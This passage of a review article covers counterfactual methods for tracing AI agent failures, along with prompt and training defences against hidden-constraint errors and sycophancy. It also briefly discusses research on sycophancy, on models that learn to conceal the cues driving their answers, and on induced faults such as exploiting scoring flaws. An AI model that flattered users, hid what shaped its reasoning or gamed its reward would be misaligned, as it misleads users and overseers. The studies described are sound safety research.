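| MedBrowseComp (medical web search) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | 0.84 | Predicted outcome |

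In total, 555 of 1,299 failures were repaired, or 42.7%. For 354 of these repairs, a language model predicted the outcome and no program ran the changed steps. Bonagiri and colleagues hand-checked 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks. Of those they could judge, 91% were correct on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp.

CausalFlow requires the agent to record its work as separate, labelled steps. In this format the agent solved 75.0% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 88.1% when it answered normally. The repairs raised accuracy back to 88.1%, so they only made up for what the format had lost. In programming, asking the model to review and rewrite its own code repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow, though with larger changes.

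The model that writes the repairs is also given the correct final answer and told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of proposed edits that succeeded fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. It did not fall in arithmetic or programming. A model given the answer can write it into many different steps, and an edit that succeeds this way is weak evidence that the original step caused the failure.

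CausalFlow also has no placebo, and it makes three tries at every step, which raises the odds that one succeeds by chance. If each rerun had an independent 7% chance of success without any useful edit, at least one of the three would succeed about 20% of the time. The repairs are useful as candidate corrections, but interpreting them as causes would require a placebo at the same step.

### Several linked errors

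Sometimes a run fails only because two steps both went wrong. Shah divides responsibility between the steps using Shapley values, the method introduced earlier for parts of a prompt. v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent chooses its actions at the other steps again.

In Shah's test case, each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. The probability of failure is therefore 0.09 if it repeats both choices, 0.3 if one of the original errors stays in place, and 1 if both do. Each step has a Shapley value of

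½ (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

Shah's estimates from simulated runs were 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Testing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second. These add up to 1.61, more than the total effect of 0.91, because a rerun from the first step also repeats the second.

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) studies links between kinds of error across many runs. It uses two collections of logs with several marked errors per run: TRAIL, with 148 runs and 19 kinds of error, and MAST, with 393 runs and 13 kinds. It counts error A as a possible cause of error B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. Removing links that other links could explain leaves 13 candidates in TRAIL and 23 in MAST.

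They then tested whether each candidate error, A, caused a later error, B. A language model rewrote the step containing A, and they reran the agent's later reasoning with every tool returning its original output. One judge checked that A was gone, and another checked whether B still occurred. The measured effect was the drop in how often B occurred after the rewrite. Repairing formatting errors, for example, reduced later failures to keep track of context.

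Holding the tool outputs fixed prevents changes in search results from affecting the comparison, but it also excludes errors that spread through the tools. If a corrected step leads to a better search query, the agent still receives the results of the old one. The test is also biased towards finding an effect, because every run in it originally contained error B. B could therefore only persist or disappear, and the formula does not subtract the drop in B that would occur in reruns without the repair.

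Hou and colleagues used the links to help language models find errors in logs. The model first lists the errors it sees, then uses the links to look for others. On the part of TRAIL based on GAIA tasks, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, from 33.5 to 42.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 37.1 to 30.3. When the researchers built the links from 80% of the logs and tested two models on the rest, F1 rose by 1.9 to 12.4 points. These gains do not confirm that the links are causal, because the detector also uses links supported only by correlation. Hou and colleagues did not test whether repairing the earlier errors makes agents succeed more often.

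### Replacing one of the model's earlier replies

A model's earlier replies in a conversation become part of its later input, so a mistake in one reply can affect the next. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2027) examined tasks on which models did well when given all the information at once but worse when the user provided it over several messages. The researchers replaced one earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model regenerate all its later replies. This edit removes a possible cause of the error without giving the model the answer.

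In 151 of 237 conversations (63.7%), replacing at least one reply improved the result. Among the 157 conversations with a pass-or-fail outcome, 48.4% had a reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Both figures use the best of about six replacements per conversation. In an average conversation, 31.5% of the replacements improved the result, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made the result worse.

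For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the researchers also ran the missing baseline: they kept the original reply and regenerated only the later ones. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than this baseline, 127 did equally well and 35 did worse. The average gain was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. So some earlier replies did contribute to the errors, but far fewer than the 63.7% might suggest. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even though the model was set to avoid random choices.

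Deleting every earlier reply would be a poor defence. Across 2,973 conversations, replacing them all raised the average score by only 0.027. On pass-or-fail tasks, it corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average score rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained code that the model still needed.

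*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents. It deletes one of ten retrieved documents at one step, replays the rest of the run, and attributes every later difference to the deleted document. This is correct only if the agent would have repeated the run exactly with no document deleted, which needs to be tested separately.

### Restoring the environment, and the cost of reruns

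A rerun is informative only if the agent resumes in the same situation as before. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and let a fixed program, rather than a language model, continue from it. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of 24 when it was 20%. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail.

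Several copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. Saving the position in the random sequence removed all the differences. The final results were the same in every condition, so the experiment does not show that such differences change whether an agent succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how often an unedited restored run matches the original before interpreting any edit.

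Outside a simulation, websites change between runs, and repeating a refund or an email has real consequences. Shah's demonstrations therefore use simulated tools, and Canale and Soulis check that every replayed action produces exactly the same observation as before. The agent's mistake may also have changed the environment. If the agent deleted a file, correcting the record of its actions does not restore the file, so a researcher who wants to measure the mistake's total effect has to restart from before the deletion.

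Reruns can also be expensive. Bonagiri and colleagues spent about $85 on their four main experiments, or 15 cents per repair, but they mostly predicted outcomes instead of rerunning the agent. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's test had 66 steps on average. Testing one edit at every step of a run that long, with five continuations for the edit and five for the placebo, would take 660 continuations. Reading the log first helps to choose which steps to test. DoVer did this and needed about three edits per failed task on web research and general assistance.

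## Prompts designed to prevent a known error

Once experiments have identified the cause of an error, a developer can try to prevent the error with a defence, which is a change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding system. The easiest defence is to add an instruction to the prompt, since this needs no training and no access to the model's internals. Some models did much better on the Explicit versions in CORE-100, where the prompt states the otherwise hidden constraint, so they might also improve if instructed to look for hidden constraints themselves.

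### Scoring the gain and the harm

An instruction of this kind may help a model notice a constraint that applies, but it may also lead the model to act on one that does not. Li and colleagues therefore score each prompt on both the Active and the Removed version of every scenario:

gain = p_A with the prompt − p_A without it

harm = p_R with the prompt − p_R without it

change in selectivity = gain − harm

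As before, p_A and p_R are the probabilities that the model acts on the constraint when it applies and when it does not. Negative harm means that the prompt reduced over-activation.

A single accuracy figure mixes the two effects in proportions that depend on the test. If the constraint applies in a share w of the questions, then

change in overall accuracy = w × gain − (1 − w) × harm

Suppose a prompt raises accuracy by 20 points on questions where the constraint applies and lowers it by 30 points on questions where it doesn't. A test with only the first kind of question would show an improvement of 20 points, but a test with equal numbers of both kinds would show a loss of 5 points. The prompt raises overall accuracy only if the constraint applies in more than 60% of the questions, and most everyday questions about walking or driving probably don't involve a car wash.

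### Three prompts on four models

Li and colleagues tested three instructions, each placed before the question. They told the model to think step by step (chain of thought), to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed (precondition listing), or to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires (goal decomposition). They preregistered 12 comparisons, testing each instruction on four models.

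A counterfactual check was also tried, which tells the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt is missing and to ask whether its answer would still work. This check was left out of the main analysis because it hints at the contrast that the paired versions measure.

| Model | Prompt | Gain | Harm | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Chain of thought | +0.004 | −0.005 | +0.009 |
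| | Precondition listing | −0.031 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| | Goal decomposition | −0.054 | +0.002 | −0.056 |
| | Counterfactual check | +0.003 | +0.073 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chain of thought | +0.004 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| | Precondition listing | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 |
| | Goal decomposition | +0.004 | +0.019 | −0.014 |
| | Counterfactual check | +0.004 | −0.004 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chain of thought | 0.000 | +0.013 | −0.013 |
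| | Precondition listing | 0.000 | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| | Goal decomposition | −0.010 | −0.020 | +0.010 |
| | Counterfactual check | −0.010 | −0.036 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chain of thought | +0.017 | +0.013 | +0.004 |
| | Precondition listing | +0.026 | +0.036 | −0.010 |
| | Goal decomposition | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| | Counterfactual check | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |

Only one of the 12 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, goal decomposition raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, already one of the most selective models, by 0.041 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.074). The same prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, but that drop was not significant after correction.

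Without the Removed versions, a test of precondition listing on DeepSeek R1 would have been misleading. The gain of 0.026 has a confidence interval entirely above zero, so the prompt would have passed as a small improvement, but the harm of 0.036 on the Removed versions more than cancels that gain.

The counterfactual check did much more harm. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the Active versions barely changed, but the share of cases in which the model acted on absent constraints rose from about 12% to about 43%, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Li and colleagues suggest that imagining the resource as missing makes the model answer as if the constraint always applied. The same instruction had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

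Li and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lack of gain to its high accuracy on the Active versions, which leaves little room for improvement. But it had plenty of room to improve on presence constraints, where it was right only 47% of the time. These account for nearly all of its roughly 59 wrong answers to the 700 Active questions, and each of the four prompts reduced the number of wrong answers by only about three. Telling GPT-5.4 to list preconditions evidently did not make it account for the need to have the car there.

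The experiment tested one wording of each prompt, so other wordings may work better. Most of the confidence intervals extend 3 to 7 points on either side of the estimate, so some of the prompts tested may have benefits too small to detect with 100 scenarios.

### An overall gain that hid a loss

Precondition listing had looked much more successful on HOB. The table shows the share of prompts that each model answered correctly all ten times, without and with the instruction.

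| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies (142) | Constraint removed (141) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

An early version of Li and colleagues' paper reported only overall gains and attributed them to models listing preconditions before they answer. The breakdown for Llama 4 Scout contradicts this. The instruction was meant to help the model notice constraints, but the model got 14 fewer prompts right where the constraint applies. It still gained 33 overall, because it got 42 more right where the constraint does not apply and five more among HOB's variants and controls.

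The prompt still raised the average of Llama's two paired scores from 47.7% to 57.6%, because the model had been so prone to over-activation. A developer who cares equally about both kinds of error might therefore keep the prompt. But it made the car wash error more common, so it would not help a developer who wanted to prevent that error.

With the same instruction, GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt in HOB, but its selectivity fell on CORE-100. Li and colleagues cannot attribute the difference to a single factor. HOB's paired prompts differ in much more than the constraint, a language model graded the answers, and requiring ten correct answers rewards consistency as well as accuracy. CORE-100 provides better evidence because it is more tightly controlled.

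### Much larger harm in an earlier study

An earlier study by the same group, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, reported that the same four prompts did far more harm. Li and colleagues tested them on ten models, using an earlier set of 100 scenarios. In all 40 combinations of prompt and model, accuracy on the Removed versions fell by 0.28 to 0.65, while accuracy on the Active versions changed by −0.08 to +0.11. They concluded that prompting cannot repair the error.

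Four models appear in both studies. With chain of thought, precondition listing and goal decomposition, their harm ranged from 0.35 to 0.64 in the earlier study but from −0.03 to +0.05 in the later one.

The grading may explain this gap. The earlier study used one judge, Qwen3-32B, for every answer. The later audit showed that a judge shown the original constraint can reject almost every correct answer to a Removed version. The earlier paper does not specify which constraint text its judge received for the Removed versions, but three details suggest a measurement problem.

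- **A setting with no effect:** In a related experiment, the researchers varied how many tokens the models could spend on reasoning. DeepSeek R1 has no such setting, so they recorded a value that did nothing. Its accuracy on the Removed versions was nevertheless between 17% and 20%, compared with 76% in the baseline.
- **An impossible score:** The results list an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6.
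- **Baselines that match HOB:** Without any added prompt, the ten models' scores on the Removed versions are within three points of their HOB scores. HOB's judge was told that the constraint had been removed. The researchers may therefore have graded the baselines with the right information and the later runs without it.

A bias of this kind could be large enough to explain why GPT-5.4's measured accuracy on the Removed versions fell from 79% to 32% with chain of thought. If its true accuracy had not changed, the judge would have had to reject 59% of its correct answers, and the judge in the audit rejected 99%.

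Biased grading is therefore the most likely main cause, but this is unproven. The scenarios also changed between the studies, and human raters had not yet validated the earlier ones. Regrading the stored answers with instructions that omit the constraint would show whether biased grading is the main cause. It would also test the researchers' explanation that the prompts make models mention the constraint and then act on it, because that analysis relies on the same grades.

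### Rewriting a statement as a question

Defences against sycophancy have had better results. Dubois and colleagues found that models respond less sycophantically to questions than to statements, so they tested two ways of turning the user's statement into a question.

In the one-step version, the answering model first repeats the user's message as a question, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", and then answers it. In the two-step version, another model rewrites the message as a question, and the answering model receives only that question. For comparison, a model is instructed to repeat the message unchanged and respond "without being sycophantic".

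| Defence | Coefficient | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of rewriting did better than the instruction. The control condition kept the rest of the prompt the same, so the extra text alone is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers put the one-step instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Users can also ask a question instead of stating what they believe.

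These results cover only excessive agreement. The experiment could not measure whether answers became more accurate, because the topics have no clear right answer. Part of the improvement may also come from the scoring, since a neutral question leaves little room for excessive agreement. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could subtly change what a user means, and that people who need emotional support may receive less of it, but they did not measure either effect.

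### Considering the opposite opinion

Bhalla and Gligorić found the plain instruction even less dependable when they used SWAY to test it on contested questions. They told six models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This lowered some models' sycophancy scores but raised Llama 4 Scout's. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain.

Their alternative is to ask the model what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. The prompt contains ten worked examples with the same five steps.

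1. Identify what the user suggests and give an initial answer.
2. Answer as if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Decide which answer general knowledge supports.
4. Answer while ignoring the user's suggestion.
5. Give a final answer.

The table compares scores with and without this defence. The scores without it are averages over the four sentence forms tested earlier. A negative score means the model tends to move against the user's suggestion.

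| Model | Medium certainty, no defence | With defence | High certainty, no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | – | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

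Four of the six models ended with scores close to zero. Gemma improved but still said "yes" about 2.3 times as often when a very certain user suggested "yes" as when the user suggested "no". Bhalla and Gligorić report a drop from 1.40 to 0.02 for Claude Opus at high certainty, but their detailed scores give an average starting score of only 0.45.

They conclude that the defence over-corrects Claude Haiku. This is clearest at medium certainty, where the model had no average bias without the defence but was biased against the user with it. At high certainty, the model already moved against the user without the defence, and adding it changed little.

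The worked examples may contribute to the over-correction. In all ten, the initial answer contradicts the user's suggestion, although the final answer agrees with it in five. A model that copies this pattern will always start by opposing the user. Testing the prompt with examples in which the initial answer agrees with the user half the time would show whether the pattern matters.

The counterfactual prompt also differs from the plain instruction in more than the counterfactual question. It provided examples and let the models reason in writing, whereas the plain instruction required a single-token reply. Testing a version with ten ordinary reasoning examples would show how much of the improvement comes from considering the opposite opinion.

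Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether the defence caused one kind of harm, which is that the model ignores good evidence. A model that ignored everything the user said would do this and still score zero on SWAY. With the defence in use, they gave Claude Sonnet 100 questions with added evidence for or against the claim, and its answers still responded to the evidence. They tested only this model, which had also written the evidence. Claude Haiku would have been a more demanding test because it tends to shift its answers away from the user's view.

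The defence partly carried over to other tasks. The same examples, all taken from debates, also lowered most models' scores on moral judgements from Reddit and on comparisons between two answers. But on the comparisons, they raised Gemma's score at medium certainty and again pushed Claude Haiku's score below zero.

### Removing a feature or telling the model to ignore it

The success of rewriting suggests that removing a harmful feature from the input works better than telling the model to ignore it. The best defence was the two-step version, in which the user's statement does not reach the answering model. The improvement was smaller with the one-step version, which leaves the statement in the prompt. However, the two-step version also uses a second model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the statement.

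Another experiment by Dubois and colleagues provides a counterexample. The model changed "I believe" to "the user believes" before it answered. This lowered the coefficient from 1.42 to 1.19, whereas the instruction not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73. The rewording removed the first person, which had only a small effect to begin with, but left the opinion in place.

SWAY's defence is a different kind of counterexample, because it leaves the user's opinion in the prompt and still brought the error close to zero in most models. Removing material from the prompt therefore has no general advantage. It seems to work well when it removes whatever causes most of the error, so the earlier experiments on separate features are useful for choosing a defence.

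Even then, removing a feature can do harm if the feature is sometimes useful. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, models corrected 52.8% of their wrong answers when the user's opinion was correct. A defence that hides every opinion would prevent some errors but also lose these corrections. A filter could remove the distance from the car wash question, but the same filter would make it impossible to advise someone who is walking to a coffee shop. Removal is safest when the feature is irrelevant in every prompt that the defence changes.

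### Warnings about false details in medical cases

A doctor may not know which detail in a patient's record is false, so a defence cannot always remove it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) tested whether a cautionary prompt helps. They wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease, and counted an error when a model elaborated on that detail as if it were real.

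The prompt lowered the average error rate across six models from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always choose the most probable token did not significantly reduce errors.

The improvement is large, but the models still accepted many false details. Every case contained a fabrication, so the experiment could not show whether the warning also makes models doubt real but rare findings, which could be dangerous in practice. Researchers could measure this harm by replacing each invented test or disease with a real but unusual one and counting how often the warning leads a model to reject it.

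### A template that failed in a longer prompt

A defence that works in an experiment must also work alongside the other instructions in a real product. Jo tested this with STAR, a job interview template that asks for the situation, task, action and result. In Jo's first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly when it had no system prompt, or one that only told it to act as an expert adviser. When the prompt also included the template, the model was right in 17 of 20 attempts. When it was given facts about the user instead of the template, including where the car was parked, it was right in 6 of 20.

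Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. This fits the explanation, but it is an observation about text the model wrote itself. A direct test would supply the task description and vary only its subject.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then put the same template in the prompt of a real product that helps people during job interviews, and tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

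| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Short prompt of about 10 lines | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 in a repeat |
| Product prompt of over 60 lines, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Product prompt of over 60 lines, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Only two of the six correct answers in the last row mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The difference between the two profiles was also statistically significant, so even background information about a job candidate affected the answers.

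According to Jo, other instructions in the product prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", make the model state its conclusion before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model first recommended walking, worked through the template, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. By then, a user reading the answer as it appeared would have seen the wrong advice.

That example makes the explanation plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The product prompt also tells the model to play a candidate in a job interview and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Any of these differences could have caused the failure. Jo also had the model's extended thinking turned off, so it could not reason before its visible answer.

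The follow-up did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the perfect score with the short prompt may be partly due to a better model. Neither study included a question where walking is correct, such as a trip to buy a gift card, so a prompt that always made the model recommend driving would have scored 100%.

Changing one part of the product prompt at a time would narrow down the cause. Jo suggests moving the template to different positions and testing prompts of intermediate length. Deleting only the instruction to lead with specifics would test the proposed explanation more directly. Asking the gift card question under each prompt would show whether any recovered accuracy comes from attention to the constraint.

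## Training a model to ignore or to use a feature

An instruction in the prompt may stop working when a developer adds other instructions around it, as happened to Jo's interview template. Training avoids this problem because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes every prompt. Most of the methods below use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples.

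### Edited copies of training items

A model can learn a shortcut when a feature predicts the right answer in its training data. Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of the training items in which the feature stays but the right answer changes, so the feature no longer predicts the answer. In natural language inference, for example, a second sentence with "nobody" usually contradicts the first, as "Nobody is on the stage" contradicts "A singer is performing on the stage". If an editor changes the first sentence to "The stage is empty", the second sentence now follows from the first.

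Besides the film reviews described earlier, Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers edit items from SNLI. A classifier given only the second sentence of each item was right 69% of the time when trained on ordinary data, but 44% when trained on originals and edits together. The table shows results for classifiers given both sentences.

| Training data | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on edited items |
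|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 64.3% |

With the amount of training data held constant, including edited items in training raised accuracy on edited test items by 11.7 points and lowered it on original ones by 4.3. The edited training and test items came from the same process, so the classifier may partly have learned the editors' habits.

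Tests on data from other sources were less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited items to the training data improved accuracy on such data, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited items. The edited items could also make models worse on items designed to be challenging.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes such results to a lack of variety in the edits. Suppose editors reverse film reviews only by swapping adjectives, such as "brilliant" for "dull". The remark "I checked my watch twice" will appear in both positive and negative reviews, so the model learns to ignore a useful clue. Editors can also strengthen a shortcut, such as by inserting "not" whenever they need a contradiction.

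*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supports this explanation. Its automatic method makes larger changes to film reviews than crowd workers made, and classifiers trained on the changed reviews did better on most outside datasets than classifiers trained on the workers' edits. The classifiers trained on the workers' edits still did better on test reviews that people had edited. Small edits are useful in an experiment because they isolate a feature, but training seems to benefit from more varied edits.

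### The same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would if the cue were absent. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B, choosing the option at random.
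3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response when it sees the question with the cue.

The training does not require knowing the right answer, because its target is the model's own response. The suggested option is sometimes correct, so the model cannot succeed just by avoiding it.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested it on new datasets with that cue and eight others. For most cues, the error rate in the table measures how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it measures how often the model's answer changed. The control model received further training on its own responses to questions without cues.

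| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

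The error nearly disappeared for the trained cue. For untrained cues it fell by 16 points on average, but the control accounts for 5 of those points. The average reduction on untrained cues was 20% of the original rate when the trained cue had a single wording and 37% when its wording varied. Training had no clear effect on errors caused by the order of the options, perhaps because the prompt contains no cue text to ignore. It also did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question.

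Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell to 61.1% in the control, so the cues were probably not responsible. Accuracy fell more on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model had apparently become less likely to follow the user's text, even when the task required it.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated the method on five newer models and compared it with a version that acts on activations. They had first tried activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. Copying all the prompt's activations from a run without the cue raised the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. The second version trains the model to produce similar activations by itself, by minimising

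loss = average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²

Here h is a hidden state of the model being trained, h₀ is the matching hidden state of the original model, and the average is over all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option that the user had suggested on MMLU questions, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

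| Model | Wrong suggestion followed: before | Response training | Activation training | Ordinary accuracy: before | Response training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.0% | 26.7% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
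| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

These sycophancy tests used new questions but kept the cue from training, so the results do not show transfer to other cues. The rates also include questions on which the model would have chosen the same wrong option without a suggestion.

Irpan and colleagues conclude that activation training tends to have fewer side effects on MMLU, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 2.5 points and barely reduced its sycophancy. The source of the target responses mattered more. Fine-tuning the same model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses instead of its own reduced its accuracy to 66.4% and made it follow more wrong suggestions than before.

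Both teams tested only wrong suggestions, so they did not measure whether the training also stops models from accepting correct ones. Consistency training always uses the model's original answer as the target, even if that answer is wrong and the user is right. Users' correct opinions fixed many wrong answers in Seo and colleagues' experiment, and fully successful consistency training would prevent all such corrections. The risk may be greater with Irpan and colleagues' training data, in which the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model could learn from these data to avoid whatever the user suggests, and doing so would improve its score on a test with only wrong suggestions.

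### Cues that still work but go unmentioned

The saved response never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it for a prompt without one. Consistency training therefore also teaches the model not to mention cues, which makes any remaining influence harder to notice. To test this, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to ignore an argument for a wrong option. They then tested both models with that cue and five others on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions.

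After consistency training, both models switched to the suggested option less often when given the trained cue. Across the untrained cues, switching fell significantly on average only in Llama. GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had planted as its own earlier reply. When a cue did change the answer, both models mentioned the cue less often than before training.

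Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model follows the cue. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue, and reinforcement learning makes responses with a higher reward more likely. The reward is

reward = −(p_cue − p_clean) × (T − p_cue)

T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't, and the two p terms are the shares of responses that choose it with and without the cue. If the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. When the two rates match, the reward is zero. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

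Rate matching reduced errors on the trained cue less than ordinary consistency training did, but it lowered the average error rate on untrained cues in both models. It mostly preserved mentions of the cue, except for the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B. Neither method significantly changed accuracy without cues. Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for consistency training, but it required 256 responses to each.

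The error rates are somewhat noisy because each model answered each test question only once with the cue and once without it. The base models answered at most 13% of the questions correctly without a cue, so some of the switches may be from one guess to another.

Consistency training can also strengthen an error that is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models with deliberately induced faults. It reduced some faults, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but made sycophancy worse. They conclude that the outcome depends on which behaviours already stay the same across the changes used in training. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

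### Biases in reward models

When developers train a language model with a biased reward model, the language model can pick up the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that might distort a reward model's scores: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used RATE's double rewriting to create pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, and asked people which response in each pair they preferred.

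The human judgements matter because a preference for lists, for example, is not a bias if readers share it. Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time, so jargon only weakly predicted their choice.

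To correct a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, then fine-tuned the reward model to keep preferring the response without it. The model's average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

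The two increases show why developers should compare a feature's effect with the right standard before training against it. Compared with people, the original reward models chose lists about as often and sycophantic responses slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. The new training pairs may also have encouraged over-correction, because the feature appears only in the worse response, which teaches the reward model to treat it as a fault. Adding the feature to the better response in half of the pairs would teach the model to ignore it.

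Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. This is only indirect evidence of a practical benefit, because the aim is for language models trained with the corrected scores to make fewer errors.

### Equal quality for different groups

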